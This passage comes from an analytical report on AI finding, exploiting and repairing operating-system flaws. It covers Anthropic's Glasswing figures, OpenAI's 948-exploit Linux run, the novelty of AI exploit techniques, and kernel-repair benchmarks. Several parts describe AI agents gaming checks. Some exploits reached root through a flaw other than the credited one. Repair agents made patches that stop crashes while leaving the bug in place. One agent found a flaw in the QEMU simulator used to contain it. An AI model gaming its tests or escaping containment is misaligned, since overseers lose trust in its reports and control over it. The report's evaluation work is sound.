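By April, Anthropic believed it had found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity. The main evidence was a set of 198 reports that professional security contractors had checked by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the reports and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if the rest of the findings held up equally well, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

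The 198 findings probably weren't typical of the rest, because Anthropic sent its most serious-looking findings to the contractors first. The contractors' agreement with the model also means less if they saw its rating before giving their own. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so Anthropic couldn't responsibly publish details of the rest. Outsiders could therefore confirm that a few impressive flaws were real, but couldn't check the thousands of others.

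Anthropic offered a partial substitute by publishing hashes of some of its unreleased documents. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the document existed in April, so Anthropic can't have invented the discovery later. Until then, nobody can use the hash to check whether a flaw is real or serious.

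Anthropic explained in a May update that the software industry usually waits 90 days after discovering a flaw before disclosing it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to update. But security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that there was "something fishy about the data that I don't understand", and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

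Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of its findings in open-source software, and Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, has been tracking it. The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

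| Anthropic's open-source findings | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Only 0.6% of the total was labeled "fixed" in November. VulnCheck concluded that Glasswing was giving maintainers more than they could handle, with disappointing results.

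The fix rate is a poor measure of how many findings are real, because most findings haven't reached the stage where anyone could fix them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that people had reviewed about 6,000 of over 29,000 candidates. A model had flagged the other 23,000 or so as flaws, but no human had examined them. A duplicate finding may well be a real flaw, but if someone else reported it earlier, it isn't one that people missed.

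KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the same dispute, found that some of VulnCheck's criticism was sound and that some relied on a reading that Anthropic's figures don't support. It also pointed out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. When a partner such as Microsoft uses the model on its own code and patches flaws without announcing them, those flaws don't appear in the public record. This is a large gap for operating systems, since Windows is closed-source.

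The public CVE catalogue provides a check that doesn't rely on Anthropic's own labels. By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 442 CVEs crediting Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed. Attackers are known to have exploited two of them. The total is far smaller than the thousands of severe flaws that Anthropic extrapolated from its sample.

The accuracy of the findings also depends on whether a person filters them first. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began sending unreviewed reports to open-source projects that asked for them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports they got this way weren't vulnerabilities. This record is much worse than the 198 hand-checked reports would suggest, but far better than Heelan's one in fifty.

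### OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel

OpenAI's experiment in October 2026 is easier to assess, because it covered one operating system and the company published numbers for every stage. *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, gives the fullest set. OpenAI's system used a cybersecurity model that the company hadn't yet released, and worked on the current Linux kernel code in an isolated environment.

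Its scout agents first picked out 5,034 areas of code, covering 2.8 million lines, or about 7% of the kernel. The areas averaged about 550 lines each, far fewer than the 3,300 lines Heelan gave o3. Analyst agents then read the selected code, and after 12 hours they had flagged 2,308 candidate flaws.

Next the system tested whether the candidate flaws were real. Agents wrote small test programs and ran them on virtual machines with tools that detect memory errors. In 30 hours they reproduced 1,724 of the candidates. The other 584 may include real flaws, because the system ran out of time or couldn't create the right conditions for some of them.

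Other agents tried to turn the reproduced flaws into attacks. They produced 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary account root access and 291 demonstrations that leaked private kernel information. Many of the root exploits relied on the same flaws, and after OpenAI merged the duplicates, 948 distinct flaws remained. The whole run cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's prices for access to its models.

| Stage | Number | Compared with the stage before | Total cost divided by number |
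|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of code selected | 5,034 | | $241 |
| Candidate flaws | 2,308 | 0.46 per area | $526 |
| Flaws reproduced | 1,724 | 74.7% | $704 |
| Root exploits | 1,169 | 67.8% | $1,038 |
| Distinct flaws giving root | 948 | 81.1% | $1,280 |

Overall, 41% of the candidates ended up as distinct flaws with a working root exploit. The 67.8% in the table only approximates the success rate, because several exploits could share a flaw. Dividing the 948 distinct flaws by the 1,724 reproduced ones gives a more conservative estimate of 55%.

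The biggest change since 2025 is in the third row. Heelan had to read about fifty reports to find a useful one, whereas OpenAI's agents reproduced three-quarters of their candidates before a person needed to look at any. The two ratios don't measure quite the same thing, but the change is clearly toward less human checking. A candidate that fails its test uses some computing time, which is much less expensive than a kernel developer's time.

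According to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), OpenAI compared its costs with prizes at the hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN, where an exploit of this kind has earned $20,000 to $70,000. At those rates, 948 exploits would be worth roughly $19 million to $66 million, though nobody would pay that much, since prizes are high partly because such exploits are scarce. But an average cost of $1,280 is low enough that many more people could afford to look for them.

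In an earlier run in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited 166 distinct flaws of the same type for $513,690, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). That is $3,095 per flaw. The October run cost 2.4 times as much and found 5.7 times as many flaws, so the cost per flaw fell by almost 60% in three months, even though Linux developers had used that time to fix flaws and strengthen the kernel. One would ordinarily expect a second search to be harder because the easiest flaws are already gone.

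The scouts chose code that seemed worth auditing, so the other 93% of the kernel probably has fewer flaws per line, and multiplying 948 by fourteen would probably overestimate the total. Nobody knows how many flaws the agents overlooked in the code they did read, because there is no complete list. Heelan could calculate a hit rate only because he already knew about one flaw in the code he tested. Benchmarks made from known flaws help to estimate how many flaws models miss, although models may have seen some of the answers. According to Anthropic, models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in one such benchmark, CyberGym, at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

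### How much the doubts take away

All 948 exploits were local privilege escalations, which require an existing account on the machine, and OpenAI had tested them on particular configurations. As Antipov notes, the results don't mean that someone could break into any Linux server remotely. Needing an account makes each flaw less dangerous than a remote one such as Carlini's from 2003. But attackers often get into an ordinary account first, for example through a weak password or a flaw in a website, and then need this kind of exploit to take over the machine.

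The agents attacked a standard version of Linux with its usual protections on, including randomised memory addresses. Leong (2026) writes in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* that the agents' job included testing exploits against those defences.

Far fewer of the exploits worked on a tougher setup, however. Google runs a contest called kernelCTF, in which people attack a hardened version of Linux that exposes less of the kernel. OpenNET reports that only 21 of OpenAI's root exploits and 25 of the information leaks worked there. Those 21 are under 2% of the 1,169. A system administrator could reasonably conclude that careful configuration would have blocked nearly all of them.

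Contestants demonstrated 26 root exploits in kernelCTF during all of 2026, and some of them may have had help from AI. One automated run nearly matched that total, on the target that the contest's organisers had designed to be hard.

Some of the exploits may also have used a different flaw from the one OpenAI credited. In one early run, 20 of 200 successful attacks reached root through a flaw other than the one the agent was supposed to be testing. An agent trying to exploit a harmless flaw may find another way in, and a system that checks only for root access will then credit the harmless flaw. OpenAI noticed the problem and tightened its checks. Even without the tighter checks, an error rate of one in ten would leave about 850 of the final 948.

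In a related incident, an agent trying to exploit a kernel flaw kept getting crashes and worked out that the cause was a flaw in QEMU, the software simulating its test machine. It reported that flaw too, and the system later built an exploit for it. The agent's correct diagnosis is reassuring about the accuracy of the results, but the QEMU flaw is a reason for concern about using QEMU to contain such agents.

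OpenAI developed the model, designed the test and counted the results. It had an obvious interest in a large number, and outsiders can't rerun the experiment because they don't have the model. But an exploit either turns an ordinary account into root or it doesn't, so there is much less room for generous interpretation than in a severity rating. According to OpenNET, people checked every exploit and proposed patch at the final stage. This fits with OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which describes a programme with the security firm Trail of Bits in which engineers review findings from the company's models.

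OpenAI also reported at least ten exploitation techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted, but the 948 flaws would exist even if every exploit had used a known technique.

The best evidence from outside OpenAI is how Linux developers responded to the reports. By the end of the ten days of running and analysis, they had merged fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws (6.4%) into the main kernel. Patches for another 43 were ready, and 299 more were under public discussion. Together, the three groups cover 43% of the flaws. Kernel maintainers don't work for OpenAI and have good reason to reject changes that fix nothing, so a merged fix is meaningful confirmation that a flaw is real. Public discussion is much weaker evidence because the maintainers may still decide that a report is wrong or unimportant.

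Radar Digital notes that these numbers partly reflect independent work by the Linux community. When a developer fixes a flaw without having seen OpenAI's report, that is strong evidence that the flaw existed, but also that people hadn't missed it, or at least wouldn't have for much longer. Nobody has published how many of the 61 were fixed this way.

Flaws found by AI are getting harder to distinguish from flaws found by people, because people increasingly use AI to look for them. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, recently helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, including Linux, according to TechSpot (2026). The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman has charted the combined effect of human and AI searches on Linux. Each release fixed about 500 CVEs for several years, and the number is now approaching 2,000.

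## Has AI used attack techniques that nobody had described before?

AI probably has, but the best evidence isn't public. OpenAI reports that its agents attacked the Linux kernel with at least ten exploitation techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted, and it has withheld the details. Most other published AI attacks are less novel. They exploit old kinds of mistake in new places, or combine known steps in a new order.

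According to CSET, most newly discovered vulnerabilities closely resemble ones that people have already reported, so human researchers, too, often look for further examples of a familiar mistake. CSET notes the common criticism that language models lack creativity and mostly reflect their training data, but argues that this can be a strength in this kind of work. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of use-after-free flaws is well prepared to recognise another one.

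Human researchers rarely discover new classes of vulnerability. If the whole profession found one only every few years, an AI could find thousands of flaws in a year, none of them in a new class, and still match an extremely productive human team.

### Old mistakes, new sequences

The Linux flaws that Nicholas Carlini found with Claude Code were hard to find, but they are clear examples of the lowest grade, a new instance of a known class. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* recounts a talk in which Carlini described them as heap buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. Programmers have known about this mistake for decades.

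Severity, too, is separate from novelty. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), quoting a report by Axios, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model also found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. "High severity" describes how much damage an attacker could do, and an ordinary mistake can allow a great deal of damage.

Claude Mythos Preview's exploits reached the second grade, new combinations of known steps. Carlini and colleagues report that one chained four vulnerabilities in a web browser to escape both the browser's own enclosure for untrusted pages and the operating system's enclosure around the browser. Another let anyone on the network gain root access without an account to a machine running FreeBSD, a relative of OpenBSD. It used return-oriented programming, stringing together 20 fragments of existing code.

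An expert would recognise all these parts. Choosing and ordering them is difficult, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with the length of the chain. If steps could repeat, an attacker who knew 20 useful steps and needed a chain of seven would have 20⁷, or 1.28 billion, possible sequences, nearly all of which would do nothing.

Anthropic's tests suggest that models have become much better at making these choices. The company asked two models to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine (the part that runs the code in web pages) into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Opus 4.6 had presumably read much of the same public writing about exploits, so Mythos Preview probably did better at least partly because it was better at using what it had read.

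### An expert who couldn't be sure

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, January 2026) describes an experiment that shows how hard it is to tell whether a technique is new, even for an expert who has the whole exploit. Heelan, who had previously tested o3 on the Linux kernel, built agents on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and gave them a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. One of his own agents had found the flaw, so there was no published exploit for the models to have learned in training.

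Heelan set up six scenarios with different defences switched on and different goals for the attacker. The agents built more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Both first studied the source code, watched the program run, and experimented until they could read and change its memory at will. CSET had pointed out that a model might need to work this way, because many defences take effect only when a program runs and aren't visible in the flawed code.

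Heelan could test whether an exploit worked rather than judge by eye. In some scenarios, for example, a successful exploit had to open a network connection. QuickJS can't do that in normal operation, so if the connection arrived, the exploit had worked.

In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write specified text to a file. Heelan had removed all file handling from QuickJS and enabled defences that blocked the usual ways around this. The model found a solution that chained seven function calls. It took just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other attempts Heelan ran in parallel.

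Heelan says that none of the exploits broke a defence in a new and general way. They used the same known gaps that human exploit writers use. The overall chains were new, but he calls this true by definition, since nobody had known about the flaw. The solution to the hardest scenario was new to him, and he couldn't find an example of it online, but he wouldn't be surprised if professional exploit writers or people who play in hacking competitions already knew it.

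One of the 40 or so exploits might contain a new technique, but an experienced specialist searched for earlier examples and couldn't tell whether it was new. The unpublished folklore that Dullien describes makes this hard to determine.

heise online's *AI and Security* praises Heelan for documenting what he did and releasing his prompts and tools, and contrasts the study with "Trust me, bro" reports of AI attacks. So anyone who had used GPT-5.2's trick before could recognise it and say so. The experiment's main weakness is that its target, QuickJS, has about a tenth of the code of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex.

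Heelan urged AI companies to spend heavily on running their agents against harder targets, such as the Linux kernel, and to publish the number of exploits even if it was zero. OpenAI published something close to this ten months later.

### The ten techniques from the Linux run

OpenAI's Linux run produced root exploits for 948 flaws, and the company's report on the run has a section on new exploitation techniques. According to Radar Digital, OpenAI examined a sample of 166 exploits and identified at least ten techniques unknown to the outside experts it consulted. Antipov gives two broad categories of technique, one for placing objects in the kernel's memory and the other for altering data to gain privileges.

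Both categories describe jobs that kernel attackers have long needed to do. At the hotel, the first is like getting the manager to store the master keys in the one room that an expired card still opens. The second is like changing the staff list so that the desk mistakes a guest for the manager. OpenAI claims that its agents found ways of doing these jobs that the experts hadn't come across.

If the claim is right, the ten techniques belong in the third grade, above anything Heelan could confirm. They don't appear to include a new class of mistake. How impressive they are depends on how much they differ from earlier techniques. CSET lists arranging a program's memory as one of the usual steps in attacking a browser, so without the details, outsiders can't tell whether a "new way of placing objects" is a major idea or a modest variation on a standard one.

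The sample of 166 matches the number of flaws that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited in OpenAI's July run. The sample may therefore have come from July, in which case the older model was responsible for the new techniques, although Slashdot credits the newer one. One also can't extrapolate from ten in 166 to the 1,169 root exploits of the October run, since several exploits may share a technique and OpenAI may have picked the sample because it looked interesting.

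Outsiders can confirm many of the flaws, because Linux developers publish their fixes. A fix shows what was wrong with the code, but usually reveals little about the technique an attacker would have used to turn the mistake into root access. OpenAI also has more reason to keep the techniques secret than the flaws, because a technique still works on the next flaw of the same type until someone designs a defence against it, while attackers can no longer use a flaw once users install the fix. The techniques are the most novel part of the results, and may well stay secret the longest.

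OpenAI chose the outside experts who judged the techniques. Radar Digital and Slashdot both attribute the claim of novelty to the company, and neither they nor Antipov quotes an independent expert on the ten techniques. The claim is plausible, because a team that had just produced a thousand root exploits had little need to exaggerate, and a specialist in kernel attacks is a reasonable person to ask. But OpenAI is describing its own model, and nobody else can test the claim yet.

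OpenAI's claim has some support from people who didn't build the models. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Bugcrowd, a company that connects businesses with security testers, tried models including GPT, Mythos and Gemini on 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Most of the models could make the engine crash 50% to 95% of the time, according to ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning Environments for Autonomous Cybersecurity Testing* (2026). Only the most advanced ones, such as Mythos and GPT, also escaped the enclosure around the engine, which they did 68% to 73% of the time. ZenML adds that the models discovered techniques "not previously known publicly". Some people may still have known those techniques privately, and the tests were on a browser engine, not an operating system.

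### Is it only recombination?

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still say that the models are rearranging what people wrote. CSET mentions a version of this criticism, that models mostly reflect their training data, and notes that the data includes ways of exploiting common flaws that are widely available online. On this view, a model that produces a "new" technique has blended several old ones, and people deserve most of the credit.

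The usual reply is that human inventors also recombine what already exists. Heelan, who writes exploits himself, says that people in his profession don't typically come up with a new way through the defences each time. Massalin's four-instruction program used only what was in the processor's manual, and it still surprised programmers. Every exploit recombines operations that the machine already allowed, so if recombination doesn't count as invention, hardly anyone in computer security has invented anything.

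I think the reply answers the sceptic's argument, but the sceptic has a better one. Some discoveries depend on a fact that nobody has written down. Before anyone could exploit Rowhammer, someone had to learn that using one row of a memory chip could change the row beside it. A system that could only recombine existing text would never have found this, because programming manuals were written on the assumption that it couldn't happen.

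Agents can learn from running programs as well as from text. Heelan's agents learned how QuickJS behaved by experimenting on it, and one of OpenAI's agents traced a series of crashes to an unknown flaw in the software simulating its test machine. Nobody had written those facts down. But they are small facts about single programs, whereas Rowhammer overturned an assumption behind nearly all software. The operating-system results published so far include many small discoveries but none comparable to Rowhammer.

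A defender who fails to foresee an attack is in the same position whether the attack uses a new idea or combines familiar ones. The dispute over novelty therefore matters less than it seems to for the claim that AI could attack an operating system by methods no programmer anticipated. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found was only a combination of familiar mistakes, and nobody reported it for 27 years.

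The distinction matters more for predicting how far AI will go. If models can only recombine known techniques, they should eventually find fewer new attacks as defenders learn the useful combinations, although this could take a long time because there are billions of sequences to try. That reason to expect a decline wouldn't apply if models can also discover new facts about how machines behave.

### What a fair test would need

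To test fairly whether a technique is new, judges would first decide how different it must be from earlier ones, then search papers, conference talks, published exploits and competition write-ups. Some tricks are known but unpublished, so the judges would also need to ask many people who write exploits for a living. If each expert independently knew half of the unpublished tricks, there would be a one in eight chance that three experts all missed a given trick. The real chance is higher because experts learn from one another and so tend to miss the same tricks.

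The test would also have to control for training data. Testing with zero-days, as Carlini and colleagues do, does this for flaws but not for techniques. A model can attack a flaw it has just discovered with a technique from an obscure blog post, and the attack will look original to anyone who hasn't read the post.

Training data may also include material that was never public. *anaguma's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, describes a case from mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and a collaborator were working on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI researchers then told Buckmaster that an internal model had produced a proof. He asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. Exploit writers also use AI tools, so if a developer trained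 on its customers' work, a model could learn some exploit techniques that were never published.

Only a model's developer can search its training data directly, but outsiders can partly work around this by testing the model on features added to the Linux kernel after its training ended. If the model has no internet access and finds a technique that depends on one of those features, it can't have memorised the technique in training, though it might have adapted an older trick.

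Finally, the judges shouldn't have built the model, and ideally the developer shouldn't choose them. They could examine the techniques in confidence, as the experts OpenAI consulted presumably did, and publish their verdict under their own names without revealing how the attacks work. They should also receive a record of what any human researcher contributed.

Mixing in exploits written by people, without telling the judges which were which, would help. The number of unfamiliar techniques the judges found in each group could then be compared. Without that comparison, ten new techniques in 166 exploits could mean that AI is either more or less inventive than human attackers.

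## Can AI repair operating-system code correctly?

AI agents can usually stop a kernel from crashing, but many of their fixes leave the underlying mistake in place. In a 2026 test on 534 Linux bugs, the best agent stopped 74% of the crashes on its first attempt, and about 20% of its patches closely matched the Linux developers' own. The rate of correct repair is somewhere between those figures, probably closer to 20%.

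### How automated repair works

Automated program repair is a loop:

1. Locate the fault. Run the program on an input that makes it fail, and work out which code is responsible.
2. Propose a change to that code.
3. Build the changed program.
4. Test it, on the input that caused the failure and on any other tests available.
5. Stop if everything passes. Otherwise, go back to step 1 or 2 with the new error messages.

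GenProg, which Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues described in 2012, ran this loop without understanding any code. It used a genetic algorithm, as Thompson's experiment with the tone-detecting chip did. It deleted statements or copied them from elsewhere in the same program, scored each variant by the tests it passed, and made new variants from the best ones. In 2015, Qi, Long and colleagues at MIT re-examined GenProg's published patches and judged the great majority incorrect. Most amounted to deleting functionality, which is an easy way to stop a program from failing if no test checks for that functionality.

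Language models have greatly improved step 2, because a model can read the code and choose a change for a reason. But the loop still accepts any patch that passes the tests.

### A patch that stops the crash and leaves the mistake

Suppose a kernel lets programs exchange messages over connections. For each connection, the kernel keeps a record in memory that includes a count of the programs using it. When the count reaches zero, the kernel frees the record's memory. One piece of code lets a program share its connection with another program, but the programmer forgot to make that code add 1 to the count.

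| Step | Count in the original code | Count after a correct patch |
|---|---|---|
| Program A opens a connection | 1 | 1 |
| A shares it with program B | 1 | 2 |
| A closes its end | 0, so the kernel frees the record | 1 |
| B tries to read a message | The kernel crashes | B gets its message |
| B closes its end | | 0, so the kernel frees the record |

A fuzzer finds a kernel crash, and its report points to the code for reading messages because the kernel failed there. The crash disappears after an agent adds a check to that code, which tells the program it has no messages if the connection isn't on the kernel's list of live connections.

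This is a plausible patch. B no longer crashes the kernel, but it doesn't get its messages. Worse, the code for sending messages still uses the old record, whose memory the kernel may since have given to something else. The correct patch is a single line in the sharing code that adds 1 to the count.

The fuzzer's test can't distinguish the two patches because it checks only whether the kernel crashes when B reads. A second test in which B sends a message could expose the bad patch, but someone would have to think of writing it.

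### Why kernels are harder to repair than ordinary programs

An agent repairing a kernel crash often has only the input that caused it, whereas a mature application may come with thousands of tests that together describe fairly well what it should do. Bai, She and colleagues (2026) studied 6,946 fixed bugs found by syzbot, Google's service for continuously fuzzing the Linux kernel, in *SoK*, a survey of how Linux bugs get from discovery to a released fix. Of these bugs, 27% lacked even an input that reproduced the crash.

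Many of the rules a correct fix must follow are also unwritten. Kernel developers follow conventions about which lock to take first, which code may free a piece of memory, and when code is allowed to pause. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (Bai and Zhang, 2026) describes a bug in which the kernel made a network tunnel available to other code before it had finished setting the tunnel up. The accepted fix changed the order of the steps, but it also had to follow the locking rules for network connections, which weren't in the crash report.

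A crash report may not point to the part of the kernel that needs fixing. Of the 4,986 bugs whose locations Bai and Zhang could compare, developers fixed 77.5% in the file where the crash appeared, but only 3.1% in the function where it appeared. In one case, the warning came from the kernel's tool for measuring test coverage, but the fix was a single line in the short-range wireless communication code, which had failed to switch the tool off.

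Kernel code can run on every processor core at once, and devices can interrupt it at any moment, so some bugs appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way. A test can therefore pass by luck while the bug is still there. In *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*, Shehada, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that about a third of the crash-causing inputs they used didn't reliably cause a crash, so they ran each patched kernel on 26 virtual machines for ten minutes. An earlier system, kGym, had used a single virtual machine, and its reported success rate of 5.4% fell to 1.4% under the stricter test.

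Driver code is harder to test because a tester without the device has to simulate it, and the simulation may not behave like the device. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh (2026), won't accept AI-assisted patches to the kernel's "staging" drivers (ones not yet up to its usual standard) unless they fix a security bug and the sender has tested them on the actual hardware.

Finally, each attempt is slow. In the test on 534 bugs, building and running a patched kernel took about 20 minutes. An agent spent an average of 33 minutes per bug waiting for these runs and less than five minutes waiting for the language model. On a small program that builds in seconds, the same agent could have tried hundreds of changes in that time.

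Some kernel repairs avoid most of these difficulties because a developer has already worked out the correct change and a tool only has to transfer it. Bai and colleagues report that FixMorph, a tool that adapts existing fixes to older versions of Linux, correctly adapted 75% of 350 patches.

### What the kernel benchmarks found

Shehada and colleagues built a benchmark called RGym from 143 memory-safety bugs that syzbot had found. Their agent received the crash report and the code change that introduced the bug. That change is a substantial hint, although existing tools can identify it automatically about 75% of the time. The agent named the functions to edit, received their code, and returned new versions.

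With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the agent stopped 21.7% of the crashes at the first attempt. With up to three attempts, and a summary of what had gone wrong each time, it stopped 37.8%. With GPT-5 Thinking it stopped 43.4% in one attempt, for about $0.18 per bug, and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 it stopped 32.2%, for $0.73 per bug. Different versions of the agent stopped different crashes, and together they stopped 68.5%. *kAgent* reports that a more elaborate agent, which forms hypotheses from records of the kernel's execution, repaired up to 54.5% of the crashes in another collection, or 65% when told which files to edit.

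In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a larger set of bugs and distinguished between stopping a crash and fixing its cause. Their benchmark, Live-kBench, collects new bugs from syzbot every week. The first edition has 534 bugs reported between April 2024 and December 2025. Each agent received the crash report, the input that caused the crash, the kernel source code, and a tool for building and running its patched kernel. Huang and colleagues then tried 25 times to crash the patched kernel again.

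They also compared each patch with the developers' fix, using Gemini 3 Flash as a judge. To match, a patch had to have the same structure and logic as the fix, apart from differences such as variable names. They ran the judge nine times on each patch and took the majority verdict. On an earlier set of patches that people had compared by hand, its verdicts matched theirs about 90% of the time.

| Model, with up to $5.60 per bug | Crashes stopped | Patches matching the developers' fix | Matching patches as a share of crashes stopped |
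|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.6% | 8.2% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.2% | 14.7% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.2% | 19.9% | 27% |

Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 396 of the 534 crashes and matched the developers' fix 106 times. The better models stopped more crashes, and the last column shows that a larger share of their successful patches also matched the developers' fix.

Giving an agent test results had a much less encouraging effect. Without a tool for running its patched kernel, Gemini 3 Pro stopped 58.1% of the crashes and matched the developers' fix for 15.0% of the bugs. With the tool, it stopped 75.0% and matched 15.3%. Across 534 bugs, the tool led to about 90 more stopped crashes but only one more matching patch. Some of the other 89 may be good repairs with a different design. But Huang and colleagues point out that a tool that reports only whether the kernel still crashes rewards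 any change that prevents the crash.

They found three common kinds of bad patch. Some skipped the faulty code. Others replaced a bad value with an acceptable one and continued without reporting an error, much as the patch in the invented example indicated to program B that it had no messages. The third kind stopped the crash but left other parts of the kernel's records inconsistent.

Gemini 3 Pro may have recalled some of the matching patches from its training data, which ran to January 2025. On average over ten runs, it matched the developers' fix for 16.7% of the bugs fixed by then and 13.6% of those fixed later. When Huang and colleagues counted a bug if any of the ten runs produced a match, the figures were 33.0% and 26.3%. They describe this as up to a 25% advantage, which is relative; the gap is about seven percentage points. The two groups of bugs were similar in patch size and mostly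 came from the same parts of the kernel, so recall is a reasonable explanation for the gap. Still, most of the model's ability carried over to bugs whose fixes couldn't have been in its training data.

### Does a different fix mean a wrong one?

A patch that differs from the developers' fix can still be correct. In the invented example, a programmer could also remove the cause by giving program B its own connection, with a separate record and count, but Live-kBench's judge would classify that patch as different. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the share of matching patches as a lower limit on the share of valid ones, and the share of crashes stopped as an upper limit.

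Reading the patches can narrow this range. Shehada and colleagues checked 31 of GPT-4o's crash-stopping patches by hand. Ten followed the same logic as the developers' fixes. Seven changed the right functions without properly addressing the cause, and the other 14 did little more than prevent the crash. This standard was looser than Live-kBench's, but it still relied on the developers' fixes.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 63 flaws in ordinary programs to repair. The test appears in *SoK*, their analysis of a repair contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 of the flaws. Two reviewers judged whether each patch was correct. They accepted at least one patch for 33 of those 53 flaws and rejected every passing patch for the other 20. One rejected patch broke out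 of a loop too early, so some of the code after it could never run.

In the first study, about 32% of the patches that stopped a crash were correct. In the second, Claude Code had a correct patch for 62% of the flaws where at least one of its patches passed the automatic checks. If those rates held for the 74% of crashes that Claude Opus 4.5 stopped, it would have correctly repaired roughly 24% to 46% of the bugs. The lower figure is based on GPT-4o, a much weaker model than Opus 4.5, which would make it too pessimistic, while the upper figure comes from ordinary programs with better tests.

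The developers' fix isn't always right either. Sean Heelan's proposed fix for the Linux file-server flaw was inadequate. Bai and colleagues found that at least 4.1% of the kernel fixes they studied repaired an earlier fix in the same collection. One of the earlier fixes tried to keep a record in memory a little longer but didn't allow for connections that had no such record, so a model that matched it exactly would have reproduced the mistake.

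### Newer models on bugs that developers also found hard

The same survey includes a test of more recent agents, which scored very low. Bai and colleagues chose 80 syzbot crashes for which the developers' first fix had needed revision. They tried 13 methods, including agents built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.6. Two AI judges decided whether each patch resolved the same root cause as the final fix, and the researchers settled disagreements.

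The Claude Fable 5 agent fixed 3 of the 80 bugs and the Codex 5.6 agent fixed 4. The best method, CrashFixer, which imitates a developer's investigation, fixed 5. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The Claude agent also partly fixed 19 bugs, and the Codex agent partly fixed 17.

These bugs were unusually difficult, so the results can't be compared directly with Live-kBench's 20%. The agents also couldn't build or run their patches, which Bai and colleagues warn may have understated what some methods can do. In Live-kBench, however, running patches mostly helped agents stop crashes and hardly changed the share of patches that matched the developers' fix. The difficulty of the bugs therefore probably explains more of the low scores.

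Finding the right place to edit doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Methods without hints edited at least one correct file for 55% to 66% of the bugs. One method received the names of the correct files and still fixed none of the 80 bugs, and another received the functions too and fixed two. The methods with hints also differed from the rest in other ways, so Live-kBench offers a cleaner comparison. When Huang and colleagues gave the same agent and model the correct files, the share of matching patches rose only from 15.3% to 17.2%.

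An agent may instead lack the unwritten knowledge that developers use when they review each other's work. Bai and Zhang examined 1,099 bugs whose patches went through more than one version. Reviewers most often complained about the patch's written description, but they also asked for changes because of incorrect behaviour, poor design, operations that could overlap dangerously, and fixes that covered only part of the problem. One bug in a file system for Apple computers took five versions, 32 review messages and 1,166 days to fix. The first version changed 76 lines, while the final fix was two lines that set values the code had left unset.

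Bai and Zhang then tested whether an agent could use this history. They asked Claude to repair six recently fixed bugs and told it not to look up the existing fixes.

- With only the crash report and a developer's first attempt at a patch, it fixed one.
- With similar past bugs and lessons from their reviews, it fixed four.
- With additional advice from a small model trained on past revisions, it fixed five. But advice from a different small model, trained the same way, reduced the total to three.

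Six bugs are far too few to establish a success rate. But the jump from one to four came from giving the same model more information, so the low scores on hard bugs may not reflect a fixed limit on its reasoning. An agent could in principle read the kernel's entire public review history, which no human developer has time to do.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

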